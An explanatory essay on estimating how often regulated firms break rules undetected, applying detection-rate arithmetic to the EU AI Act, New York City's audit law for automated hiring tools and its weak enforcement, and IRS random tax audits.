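# Estimating how much AI breaks the rules undetected

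## What a noncompliance rate is, and why enforcement figures do not show it

The noncompliance rate of a rule is the share of those subject to it who break it, whether or not anyone notices. Authorities seldom publish this rate. Instead, they publish how many violations they found or penalised in a given year. That count rises when an authority hires inspectors and falls when it loses them, even if firms' behaviour does not change.

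The EPA Office of Inspector General (2021), the internal watchdog of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), criticized the agency's annual enforcement reports for omitting noncompliance rates, without which readers cannot judge the enforcement figures. Cynthia Giles, who ran the agency's enforcement office from 2009 to 2017, writes in *Next Generation Compliance* (2022) that the agency has no idea what the rate is for many rules. The law professors Ho and Honigsberg write in *Constructing Environmental Compliance* that the agency's economists are instructed to assume everyone will obey a new rule when they weigh its costs and benefits.

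Rules on artificial intelligence are newer, and they come in several kinds. Some ban a use outright. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, prohibits nine practices. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists them, and they include social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025. The ninth, on systems that generate child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, took effect in December 2026. Other rules permit a use but attach duties to it. The Act treats CV-sorting software and credit scoring as high-risk, but most duties for such systems start only in December 2027, and the rest in August 2028, according to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* from the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank. Labelling rules require a mark on synthetic images, sound, video and text. Providers whose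 generators were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Some rules, such as New York City's law on automated hiring tools, require published audits. Anyone can look for a label or a published audit, but outsiders can see very little when a company runs banned emotion-recognition software on its own call-centre staff. In May 2026 the Commission judged it too early to say how the bans were working.

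### From findings to a rate

One identity connects what an authority finds with what exists:

violations found = subjects checked × noncompliance rate among them × detection rate

The detection rate is the share of existing violations that a given check finds. An inspector who reads only the paperwork has a different detection rate from one who opens the computer system.

Suppose a rule applies to 10,000 firms and 500 of them break it, a noncompliance rate of 5%. The authority has a register of all 10,000 firms, which serves as its sampling frame, the list from which it draws a sample. It could never select a firm missing from this list. The authority picks 200 firms at random and inspects them. This is a random audit, and its results can represent the whole population. The sample should include about 10 violators. If inspectors recognise half of them, the authority expects to find 5.

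The authority knows only that it checked 200 firms and found 5 violators. Dividing 5 by 200 gives 2.5%, the rate of *found* violations. To get the noncompliance rate, the authority must also divide by the detection rate, which it cannot get from the inspection records.

| If a check catches this share of violators | the noncompliance rate is | and the violators among 10,000 firms number |
| --- | --- | --- |
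| 100% | 2.5% | 250 |
| 50% | 5% | 500 |
| 25% | 10% | 1,000 |
| 10% | 25% | 2,500 |

All four rows fit the five findings equally well. A larger sample does not help to choose between them, because 50 findings in 2,000 checks leave the same four possibilities. The detection rate has to be estimated from other evidence, such as a comparison of strict and lenient inspectors, which a later section explains.

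The identity also requires that inspectors never flag a compliant firm. If their false alarm rate (the share of compliant firms they wrongly flag) is 2%, the roughly 190 compliant firms in the sample produce about 4 false findings, alongside the 5 true ones. When violations are rare, even a small false alarm rate can greatly inflate the estimate.

A violator's risk of getting caught is lower than the detection rate because most violators are never inspected. It equals the share of subjects checked times the detection rate, or 2% × 50% = 1% in this example. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same calculation to a single company. An auditor who inspects 8 of the company's 20 controls (the safeguards it must keep in place) and spots a faulty one 80% of the time has a 32% chance of catching any particular fault. Over three yearly audits, the chance rises to about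 69% if the audits are independent.

An authority needs to know how many violators it misses to set the right fine. *Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) sets out the standard economic theory of enforcement, in which the fine that correctly deters a risk-neutral offender is the harm divided by the probability of detection. A violation that does $1,000 of harm and has a 25% chance of being detected calls for a fine of $4,000. At the 1% chance in the example above, the fine would have to be $100,000.

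### What finding nothing proves

Suppose the inspectors find no violations at all. That is evidence, but of a limited kind, and it has a simple formula.

If a share *p* of firms breaks the rule, and checks are random and detect every violation, the probability that *n* checks find none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *n* checks find no violations, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is the value of *p* at which this probability is 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is called the rule of three. If 300 checks find no violations, the noncompliance rate is probably below 1%, but among 10,000 firms there could still be up to 100 violators.

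In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the formula to surgeons reporting operations with no complications, for samples above 30. A surgeon with 50 clean operations has shown only that the risk of a complication is probably under 6%.

The derivation depends on both random choice and perfect detection. If a check catches only a share *d* of violators, the bound becomes 3/(*n* × *d*). The 300 clean checks then support "below 2%" if checks catch half of violators, but only "below 10%" if they catch a tenth. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, accordingly tells them to ask how thorough the search for harm was before they draw conclusions from a zero. An AI regulator whose inspectors cannot recognise a banned system could report zero violations indefinitely.

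### Catching one violator and estimating a rate

Sometimes an authority only wants to know whether there is a problem, and one violator is enough to trigger a closer look. If the noncompliance rate is *p*, the chance that *n* random checks catch at least one violator is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which rises quickly with *n*.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that auditors question AI developers on whether they understand the work their AI systems have produced, and uses this calculation to work out how many audits are needed. If a quarter of all contributions would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits. These figures assume that failures are independent and that the auditor recognises every failure. If auditors miss half of the failures, the first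 figure rises from 17 to 35.

Seventeen audits say very little about the rate, though. Had 4 of the 17 failed, the estimate would be 24%, and the truth could easily lie 20 points away on either side. The usual formula for the margin of error at 95% confidence is

margin = 1.96 × √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

where *p* is the share found in the sample and *n* the number of checks. An authority that finds violations at 5% of 400 randomly chosen firms gets a margin of about 2 points, so the rate lies somewhere between 3% and 7%. Halving the margin takes four times as many checks. The formula is rough for small samples and very rare violations, and it measures only the luck of the draw. If the inspectors miss half of what is there, the 400 checks give a fairly precise estimate of the wrong number.

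The number of checks needed to estimate a rate depends less on population size than most people expect. Estimating a rate near 50% to within 5 points takes about 152 checks in a population of 250, about 370 in one of 10,000 and about 384 in one of a million. Measurement is expensive because every industry and every rule needs its own sample.

In the early 2000s, the EPA used random inspections to measure noncompliance in a few sectors. EPA's *Expanding the Use of Outcome Measurement* (2006) reports that 34.3% (±8.1 points) of organic chemical manufacturers that produce small quantities of hazardous waste broke the waste rules. Among plants using ethylene oxide, a toxic gas, 49.2% broke the air rules, and 61.4% of cities with combined sewers did not meet the sewer requirements. A violation meant at least one breach of any requirement the inspectors examined, so the figures include minor breaches.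 The rates were far higher than officials usually claimed. For the sewer study alone, the agency gave up 214 inspections of suspected violators and paid states $150,000 to help. Giles concludes that the method is impractical for more than a handful of sectors, and adds that a regulator can learn from a random sample how many firms are violating, but not which ones.

That second complaint seems to me to ask the wrong thing of a sample; its job is the total.

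### Why suspicious cases cannot stand for the rest

Most inspections are targeted audits, which check subjects chosen because they look suspicious. This is a sensible way to catch violators, but it makes the rate among those checked, the middle term of the identity, a poor estimate of the rate in the population.

In the standard example, which Giles gives, a state has 1,000 facilities, inspects 100 that look doubtful and finds 25 in violation. Officials have often presented such a result as a noncompliance rate of 25%. But nobody has inspected the other 900, and Giles puts the true rate anywhere between 5% and 90%. (If the inspectors missed nothing, the arithmetic limits are 2.5% and 92.5%.) Enforcement officials call the 25% a hit rate. It measures how well inspectors choose their targets, and it rises when they choose better, even if no firm has changed its conduct.

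The violation rate from targeted inspections usually overstates noncompliance, while the number of violations found understates the total because it leaves out everyone the inspectors did not visit. Targeted inspections can also miss a whole type of violation, because inspectors go where they found trouble before. Malcolm Sparrow, a Harvard scholar of regulation whom EPA quotes, points out that inspection programmes of this kind cannot reveal emerging risks. Complaints have the same faults. One notorious firm may draw hundreds of them, while a job applicant rejected by illegal software may never learn that software was involved.

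Even when inspectors reach most firms, enforcement figures may not show the share of firms that break the rules, because they may count inspections rather than firms. The EPA's standard plan is for inspectors to visit a fifth of the large producers of hazardous waste every year (EPA Office of Inspector General, 2026). From 2020 through 2024, according to a summary by the law firm Mitchell Williams, they reached 5,499 of 6,827 producers, or 81%. They made 8,800 inspections and found a violation in 4,661 of them, or 53%. The share of producers with a violation could be quite different, because some producers had several visits and inspectors tend to return to the bad ones. On these totals alone, it could be as low as 25% or as high as 85% of the producers inspected. The agency already treats a rate based on 80% or more of a population as representative, so a count by firm would have given it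 a usable figure without any sampling.

The first AI figures of this kind need the same caution. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) examined 480 AI incidents and found no evidence in 77.1% of them of the post-release monitoring that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Incidents enter such a collection because something went wrong and somebody reported it, so the percentage doesn't measure monitoring of systems without reported incidents. It also counts missing evidence of monitoring as a failure to monitor. The study was more careful with the 219 incidents that fell under the EU's data protection law, leaving 92.2% unclassified because the public record contained too little information.

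A regulator can inspect some firms at random and others because it suspects them. EPA calculated that in a population of 250, 100 random inspections give a margin of error of 7.6 percentage points. If 75 of the 100 go to suspects and 25 to firms chosen at random, the margin widens to 12.7 points, which is poor but still a measurement. If all 100 go to suspects, no margin can be calculated. The US workplace safety agency was giving 55% of its inspection resources to statistical samples and the rest to complaints and known violators, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Overcoming Obstacles to Measuring Compliance* (2007).

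Random choice still requires a list to choose from. EPA Office of Inspector General (2005) found that the agency knew too little about whom it regulated to determine overall compliance in five of the six programmes under review. These gaps probably matter, because some firms are missing from the list as a result of breaking the law. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in 1993 that some states had found smaller facilities that had never applied for a permit and were harming the environment or could have. A firm that runs a banned AI system also has little reason to register. The agencies in the 2007 review built their lists from whatever records they could get. The trucking regulator had the easiest job, since every interstate trucking company must hold a registration number, while the office that enforces the minimum wage combined labour statistics, state licensing records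 and commercial business directories.

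## New York's AI hiring law and the violations its enforcer did not find

New York City regulates hiring software without a list of the firms that use it. Local Law 144, passed by the City Council in November 2021, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the city's consumer agency, began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. Researchers and state auditors have since counted what they could see from outside the firms, but none of their counts gives a noncompliance rate.

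### What the law requires, and who decides whether it applies

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) forbids employers and employment agencies to screen candidates with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website, along with the date it began using the tool. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will do so and which characteristics the tool will assess.

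The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, then divides it by the share for the most-selected group. In the city's worked example, a résumé screener selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the "impact ratio" for women is 0.98. A federal rule of thumb treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply, though it may then face claims under anti-discrimination law. An employer that publishes nothing breaks the rule even if its software is fair.

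The duties fall on the employer, even when a software vendor built the tool. They apply to jobs based at least part of the time in a New York office, to remote jobs attached to such an office, and to employment agencies located in the city. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a new violation.

The agency's rule narrows the law. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's score or ranking alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means, such as a recruiter's judgement. Suppose two employers buy the same software and both give its score 40% of the weight. The first splits the rest equally between an interview and a written test, so the software's score has the most weight and the law applies. The second gives the other 60% to a recruiter's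 reading of the application, so the law does not apply. Applicants to both firms fill in the same form and cannot tell the difference.

Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its software, and does not have to report that decision to anyone. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023) advises employers to consult experts on whether their software meets the technical part of the definition, and to keep records of every electronic tool they use in hiring. The agency keeps no public register of audits. So there is no list of covered employers to sample from, and nobody could build one from public records.

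### What 155 students found

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested what a job seeker could learn. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed profiles of 391 employers for audits and notices. Each student spent at most 30 minutes on an employer. To protect the students, the researchers had them not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send by post or e-mail, as the law allows.

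They found audits from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%). Eleven employers had posted both. Among the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

The students recorded anything that might count, and the researchers then checked it. Only 31% of the supposed audits were real. The rest included diversity statements and privacy notices. The researchers also wrote to the employers to catch what the students had missed. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and two supplied audits the students had not found. One firm said it used AI hiring tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs because of the law, so its website would look the same as that of a firm breaking the law.

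Wright and colleagues decline to interpret these results as 95% noncompliance, and they list seven possible reasons for a missing audit. The employer may not use such a tool, or may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that the law does not cover the one it uses. It may never have heard of the law, or it may still be looking for an auditor. It may have paid for an audit and kept the results private on legal advice. It may have sent its notices by e-mail, or posted the audit somewhere hard to find on its website. Some of these are violations and some are not, and researchers cannot tell which reason applies by looking at an employer's website.

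Researchers use the term null compliance for cases where outsiders cannot call a missing disclosure a violation because they cannot tell whether the rule applies. The term describes what the public knows. Each employer is complying, violating or exempt, and an investigator with access to its hiring records could find out which.

This is why the researchers say they can measure a compliance rate but not a noncompliance rate. Their compliance rate, 5% after rounding, is the share of employers in the sample that they saw complying. The noncompliance rate is the share of covered employers that did not comply, and nobody knows how many of the employers the law covers. Subtracting 5% from 100% would give the noncompliance rate only if the law covered every employer in the sample.

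### How much depends on the unknown denominator

The missing number can still be treated as an unknown. Let *u* be the share of the 391 employers that the law covers, so that there are 391 × *u* covered employers. Suppose all 18 employers that posted an audit are among them and the students missed none. Every other covered employer has then failed to post, and

noncompliance rate = (391*u* − 18) / 391*u* = 1 − 0.046/*u*

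| If the law covers this share of the 391 | covered employers | covered employers with no posted audit | noncompliance rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.6% | 18 | 0 | 0% |
| 10% | 39 | 21 | 54% |
| 25% | 98 | 80 | 82% |
| 50% | 196 | 178 | 91% |
| 100% | 391 | 373 | 95% |

The same 18 audits are consistent with perfect compliance or almost total noncompliance, depending on *u*, the share of employers the law covers. The noncompliance rate climbs steeply at low values of *u* and then flattens, so most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing whether the law covers 5% of employers or 20%. Above 25%, the rate stays between 82% and 95%. Even a rough survey of how employers use these tools would therefore narrow the range a great deal if it could show that *u* is at least 25%.

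The assumptions bias the result in different directions. If the students overlooked half of the posted audits, the true number was 36, and the estimated violation rate at *u* = 10% falls from 54% to 8%. At *u* = 50%, it falls only from 91% to 82%. But the rule requires a "clear and conspicuous" posting, so an audit that a trained student cannot find in half an hour may be a violation anyway.

Other errors make the true violation rate higher than the table shows. Some employers may post an audit without having to. One began its audit with a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered. If such firms are among the 18, fewer covered employers complied. The sample also included employers that the researchers already knew about from a pilot search, which had found 14 with audits. Some of the 18 were therefore probably in the sample because they had posted audits, and the share of ordinary employers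 with an audit is likely to be below 4.6%.

The 391 firms are also unrepresentative of the city's employers, since most had hired Cornell graduates. Software may play a different role in hiring warehouse workers or cleaners.

The violation rate for the city as a whole is very unlikely to be zero, though. Wright and colleagues cite a companion study in which audit firms said that some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Employers have a reason not to post, because a published ratio below 0.8 could become evidence in a discrimination suit. The researchers calculate that the maximum penalty for not publishing is $547,500 a year, which an employer pays only if somebody notices.

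### A 98% that counts something else

Wright and colleagues found no reliable source for *u*, the share of employers that use tools of this kind. The 26 replies to their letters may not be representative, because firms that were confident of being exempt may have been more willing to answer. The replies also reflect the employers' own reading of the rule, which is itself in doubt. Taken at face value, 3 of 26 would put *u* at about 12%, and the formula would then give a noncompliance rate of 60%.

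Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues made a longer search for *Auditing the Audits* (2025). Over more than a year, they collected every audit report they could find up to early November 2024. The 44 reports they found covered 116 audits of particular tools and positions. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, and compared this with an industry report that more than 98% of those companies use applicant tracking software.

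The 98% is at best an upper bound on *u*, because it counts companies with *any* applicant tracking software, which employers use to collect and manage applications. Gerchick and colleagues note that such software often includes automated scoring, but not all of it does, and the law expressly excludes a plain database. Even where the software does score candidates, the law covers it only if the score outweighs everything else. Some Fortune 500 companies may not hire in New York at all. An upper bound on *u* gives no lower bound on the noncompliance rate, so the two figures together don't show that nearly all large companies ignore the law.

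The researchers' data contain a more useful figure because its denominator is known. An employer that posted an audit in 2023 has in effect acknowledged that the law covers it, and the law requires a new audit every year if the employer keeps using the tool. The researchers found a 2024 follow-up to 13 of the 25 reports dated 2023. The other 12, or 48%, are possible violations.

The 12 organisations are only possible violators. An employer may have stopped using the tool, or the researchers may have missed a report. The researchers stopped looking in early November, when an audit from December 2023 would still have been valid. Some reports came from vendors, which have no duty to post anything. Still, there are fewer possible excuses here than the seven above, and a regulator could write to all 12 organisations in a morning.

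Posted audits can also be checked directly against the rule. The law requires employers to publish the date they began using the tool, but the researchers could not identify it for 86% of the 116 audits. Some of these dates may appear elsewhere on the employer's website, which the rule allows. More seriously, one auditor had tested a tool on fictitious applicants with randomly generated scores. Even this may have been legal, because the rule permits invented test data when there are too few real applicants.

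### Two reviews of the same 32 companies

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of how the agency had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. Timko and Schmidt described the audit in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, written for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and produced a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection. The law firm DLA Piper described it in a note to clients, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The two accounts agree on the main findings, but both firms have a commercial interest in employers taking the law seriously.

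The agency reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. According to Timko and Schmidt, these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting. DLA Piper adds that the agency did not use its own enforcement workbook for these reviews or consult the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, which has the technical staff.

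Two sets of reviewers looked at the same firms, which gives a rare chance to estimate a detection rate. If all 17 potential violations are real and include the one the agency found, the agency detected 1 in 17, or about 6%. If many of the 17 are not violations, the Comptroller's false alarm rate was high and the agency's detection rate was above 6%. Nobody has settled which is true, because the agency declined to investigate them all.

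The 17 are potential violations, and one company may account for several, so 17 divided by 32, or 53%, is not a noncompliance rate.

The more serious limit is that the 32 employers came from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed employers with posted audits. All 32 had published an audit, so the review could not find the most common suspected violation, which is using a covered tool without publishing one. Targeted audits usually pick the firms that look worst, but this review picked those that had done the most to comply. Neither the agency's count of 1 nor the Comptroller's count of 17 can be used to estimate how many covered employers published nothing.

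The 17 do matter for the table above, which treated all 18 employers with a posted audit as compliant. If half of those employers had broken some other part of the law, the noncompliance rate would be 77% instead of 54% at *u* = 10%, and 50% instead of zero at the lowest possible *u*.

### Why hardly anyone complained

The agency relied mainly on complaints to find violators. Mayuga (2025), then the agency's head, told a City Council committee in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that it had not received a significant number of complaints. Mayuga described an "education-first approach" and said that the agency had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new money for the task.

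The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's hotline, and posing as people with complaints about hiring software. According to DLA Piper, 75% of the calls went to the wrong place and never reached the agency. Timko and Schmidt report that one caller was told to complain to the employer supposedly breaking the law, and that most of the test calls were not recorded as complaints about hiring tools.

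If real callers fared the same, the agency heard from only a quarter of those who phoned. Multiplying its few telephone complaints by four would correct for this, but the total would still be small. More complaints are probably lost before anyone calls. The agency's instructions say that a complaint should include the name and type of the tool and an explanation of the suspected violation, which a candidate who has received no notice can rarely supply. Tips from insiders can be valuable data, as later cases of corporate fraud show, but rejected applicants lack inside knowledge.

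### The agency's reply

The agency answered that it saw no evidence of widespread noncompliance. It said it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited, and acknowledged that the auditors had provided useful insights. It accepted 10 of their 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, cross-trained staff and a record of each complaint from arrival to outcome. It also promised to consult the city's technologists, to monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and to use interviews, demonstrations of the tools and system documents in its investigations.

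Timko and Schmidt also report that the enforcing agency declined to research why there were so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violators without them. It would not fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had found, though it might look at selected ones.

The agency's main claim could be true. If its narrow rule exempts nearly everyone, *u* is close to 5%, there are few violators to find, and the 23 firms that told Wright and colleagues they were exempt were right. But the agency had no evidence of widespread noncompliance largely because it had not looked beyond the 32 firms that had published. The auditors' recommendations it refused included the two most likely to test the claim, research into the missing complaints and a search for violations that did not rely on complaints. Limited resources are a fair reason for not searching, but they leave open whether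 the claim is true.

The sources differ on whether the agency may look for violations without a complaint. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no proactive investigatory or discovery powers. Timko and Schmidt, citing the audit, report that the law allows proactive enforcement but that the agency rarely used it. The statute lets the city's lawyers go to court to correct a violation and does not require a complaint first, but it gives no express power to inspect employers or demand their records.

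The two sides may be describing different kinds of search. The agency needed no special power to read published audits, which it did for 32 companies whose names came from publications. It may need such power to make an employer that has published nothing disclose how much weight it gives to its software. The agency gave lack of resources, not lack of authority, as its reason for waiting for complaints, which supports Timko and Schmidt's reading at least for searches of published audits.

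### Enforcement in 2026

The agency has had new leadership since the start of 2026. Its commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer and competition regulator. By April, Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) was telling employers to reassess how they comply. In a speech that autumn, Levine set out an AI strategy that stressed enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. It also notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas, but describes that power in connection with the city's consumer protection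 law.

None of this shows that anyone was penalized under Local Law 144. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published in 2025. Timko and Schmidt say the audit found such actions to be rare and poorly documented, which implies that there were a few. As of August 2026, DCWP's page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, mentioned no penalties and still had the line that enforcement "will begin" in July 2023. The agency may have warned or fined employers without publicizing it.

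A City Council bill from May 2026 would create an AI office with an online complaint portal and the power to recommend enforcement (Hoodline, 2026). The New York City Council also passed Local Law 25 of 2026, which requires a study and a public report on how algorithmic tools and automated hiring tools affect employees. If the study asks a random sample of employers which tools they use and how much weight they give to the scores, it could supply the missing *u*.

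## Random audits of tax returns

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, has a list of almost everyone the tax rules apply to and a clear power to demand their records, both of which New York's consumer agency lacks for hiring software. The IRS uses these to audit a random sample of taxpayers, including people it has no reason to suspect, and to estimate from the results how much tax goes unpaid nationwide. Researchers have since checked those results against other evidence, which shows what random audits miss.

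### How the National Research Program works

The National Research Program, which runs these audits, samples from the individual income tax returns filed for a given year. IRS staff sort the returns into groups by features such as reported income, self-employment and claims for certain tax credits, then draw returns at random within each group. This method, called stratified sampling, lets the agency sample a larger share of some groups than of others. It samples a much larger share of high-income returns, which are few but involve a lot of money.

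Suppose there are a million returns, 10,000 of them with high incomes. A plain random sample of 1,000 would include about 10 of those, too few to say anything about the rich. The agency can draw 500 from each group instead, but it must then correct the imbalance with weights. Each sampled high-income return stands for 20 returns (10,000 ÷ 500), and each ordinary one stands for 1,980 (990,000 ÷ 500). If auditors find errors in 200 of the high-income returns and 100 of the ordinary ones, the raw error rate is 30%, but the weighted rate is

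(200 × 20 + 100 × 1,980) / 1,000,000 = 20.2%

Only the weighted figure describes the population.

The IRS's *Estimation of the Underreporting Tax Gap for Tax Years 2014–2016* (2022) describes how staff audit the selected returns. They compare each return with what employers, banks and others have reported about the taxpayer, and mark items that look large, unusual or questionable. They always mark certain lines that such reports cannot verify. If a simple return matches the reports and nothing seems to be missing, the IRS does not contact the taxpayer. If there are only a few simple questions, it settles them by post or telephone. For a more complicated return, an examiner meets the taxpayer, sometimes at the taxpayer's business. These audits usually cover more items than ordinary audits, and the examiner may add more later.

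Not auditing simple returns saves effort but assumes they are correct. A wage earner with a second job that pays in cash and appears in no records would pass as compliant.

The IRS's first sample covered about 45,000 returns for 2001. From 2006 it drew about 14,000 returns a year and pooled several years to get similar precision. Data are usually ready about three years after people file, and the estimate for 2014–2016 came out in October 2022.

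### The tax gap

The IRS combines these audits with other data to estimate the tax gap, the difference between the tax that people and companies owe for a year and the tax they pay voluntarily and on time. According to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), they owed about $3.3 trillion a year in 2014–2016 and paid about $2.8 trillion, which left a gross gap of $496 billion. The IRS expected to collect $68 billion of this later, so the net gap was $428 billion.

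The latest tax gap figure is a projection for 2022 of $696 billion gross and $606 billion net. Barry Johnson, who set up the agency's current research programme, breaks down the gross figure in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*. Taxpayers understated $539 billion on returns they filed on time, reported $94 billion that they did not pay on time, and owed $63 billion on returns they filed late or never filed.

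The largest part of the total is the individual income tax that people leave off their returns, which the IRS uses the random audits to estimate at $278 billion a year for 2014–2016. Nearly half of that is a statistical correction for what examiners missed. The IRS gives no margin of error for the total, because it estimates the parts with different methods whose errors are hard to combine.

The tax gap is measured in dollars and includes honest mistakes, which the IRS cannot reliably separate from evasion. GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) estimates that fraud costs between $116 billion and $304 billion a year. The audits can also supply a noncompliance rate. GAO calculates that in 2014–2015 auditors found that 65% of sole proprietors (people who run an unincorporated business alone) had under-reported their business income, by about $13,500 on average. Another 28% had reported it correctly, and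 7.5% had reported too much. These percentages have a margin of error of at most 0.2 points, but they count only the errors that auditors detected.

The IRS was due to publish a tax gap estimate for 2023 in autumn 2025. By mid-November 2026 it had not, and the 2022 estimate was still the latest, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* (2026). The agency's chief executive, Frank Bisignano, has questioned how useful the estimates are and told Congress he was reviewing how much of the gap is "addressable". Johnson accepts that a review may be warranted but argues that it should not delay the update, which would give a baseline for judging recent staff cuts. The IRS plans to start 2,264 audits of high-income individuals in fiscal 2026, down from 6,786 the year before, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS CEO Promises Audits of Wealthy as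 Democrats Slam Worker Cuts*.

The 2022 projection cannot show whether such cuts change how taxpayers behave. It applies compliance rates from the audits of 2014–2016 to a later year's returns, so it grows with the economy even if taxpayers become more honest.

### Misreporting where nobody else keeps a record

The audits are most useful for showing which kinds of income people misreport. The IRS divides income into four groups according to how much of it third parties, such as employers and banks, report to the agency. For each group, it subtracts overstatements from understatements and divides the result by the amount taxpayers should have reported.

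| What the IRS learns from others | Examples | Share misreported, 2014–2016 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The payer reports the income and withholds tax | Wages and salaries | 1% |
| The payer reports the income but need not withhold tax | Interest, dividends, pensions | 6% |
| Others report some of it | Partnerships, capital gains | 15% |
| Others report little or nothing | Sole proprietors, farms, rents | 55% |

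Wage earners may be no more honest than shopkeepers, but they have less opportunity to underreport their income because their employer has already told the IRS what they earned and sent in part of the tax. The comparison is not an experiment, and people who choose self-employment may differ in other ways, but the difference in misreporting is very large and has appeared in every estimate since 2006. A regulator could use this pattern to predict, before inspecting anyone, that violations are likely to be common where only the party bound by the rule holds the records.

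### What random audits missed at the top

The third row of the table includes income from partnerships and S corporations, private companies whose profits go on their owners' personal tax returns. The IRS acknowledges that its estimate for them may be too low. Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2025), in *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution*, studied how much random audits had missed in these businesses and in offshore accounts. They pooled 105,167 random audits for 2006–2013, including 12,003 of people in the top 1% by reported income.

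Auditors had found that about 4% of all income was unreported. The share stayed at 4% to 5% across most income levels, then dropped sharply near the top, to 0.6% for the top 0.01%. Three other sets of records suggest that the share dropped because auditors missed income the very richest Americans were hiding, not because those Americans were unusually honest.

The first comes from ordinary enforcement. The IRS audited about 17% of the top 0.01% each year, mostly because something looked suspicious, and its auditors recommended $967 million a year in extra tax. Even if everyone else in the group had paid in full, the group would have underpaid by at least 1.2% of the tax it owed. The random audits had put the figure below 0.05%. Targeted audits give a minimum for total evasion, and the random estimate was below it. Guyton and colleagues concede that chance might explain the difference, because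 the random sample has few people this rich. But even if the targeted audits had found as much as half of the group's evasion, the random estimate should have been twice the targeted total, and the data rule that out with high confidence.

The second check uses offshore accounts. In 2008 the US government began a crackdown on hidden foreign accounts, and it later let people who came forward pay penalties and avoid prosecution. Some of these people had already been through a random audit, and in 98 of those audits the examiner had checked whether the taxpayer was reporting foreign accounts. Examiners had flagged fewer than five, a detection rate of no more than about 4%. The sample is small and biased toward missed cases, because people caught by a random audit no longer had a secret to disclose. But a comparison without this bias also suggests that random audits miss most offshore violations.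 Nearly 7% of the top 0.01% later appeared on lists of people who had disclosed accounts, many times the rate of offshore violations that random audits had found.

The last check concerns private companies and uses a separate random audit of 4,515 S corporations that the IRS ran for 2003 and 2004. Examiners checked the companies' own tax returns and found about 20% of net business income unreported. In the random audits of individuals, examiners had found less than 5% of partnership and S-corporation income unreported. They usually checked whether owners had copied the company's figure onto their own return, and seldom whether that figure was right. Partnerships and S corporations supply less than 5% of income for the bottom 90% of taxpayers but about 45% at the very top, so almost half of the richest group's income was not fully examined.

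The S-corporation audits probably missed things too. Examiners found only about 5% of income unreported at large companies with owners in the top 0.1%. Yet very rich owners of large companies were the most likely to disclose using a type of insurance scheme that the IRS considers abusive.

### Why the largest violations are the hardest to see

Guyton and colleagues explain this pattern by extending the standard economic model of tax evasion, in which a taxpayer weighs the tax saved against the risk of getting caught. In their version, the taxpayer can also pay a fixed cost, for lawyers and a shell company for example, to make detection less likely.

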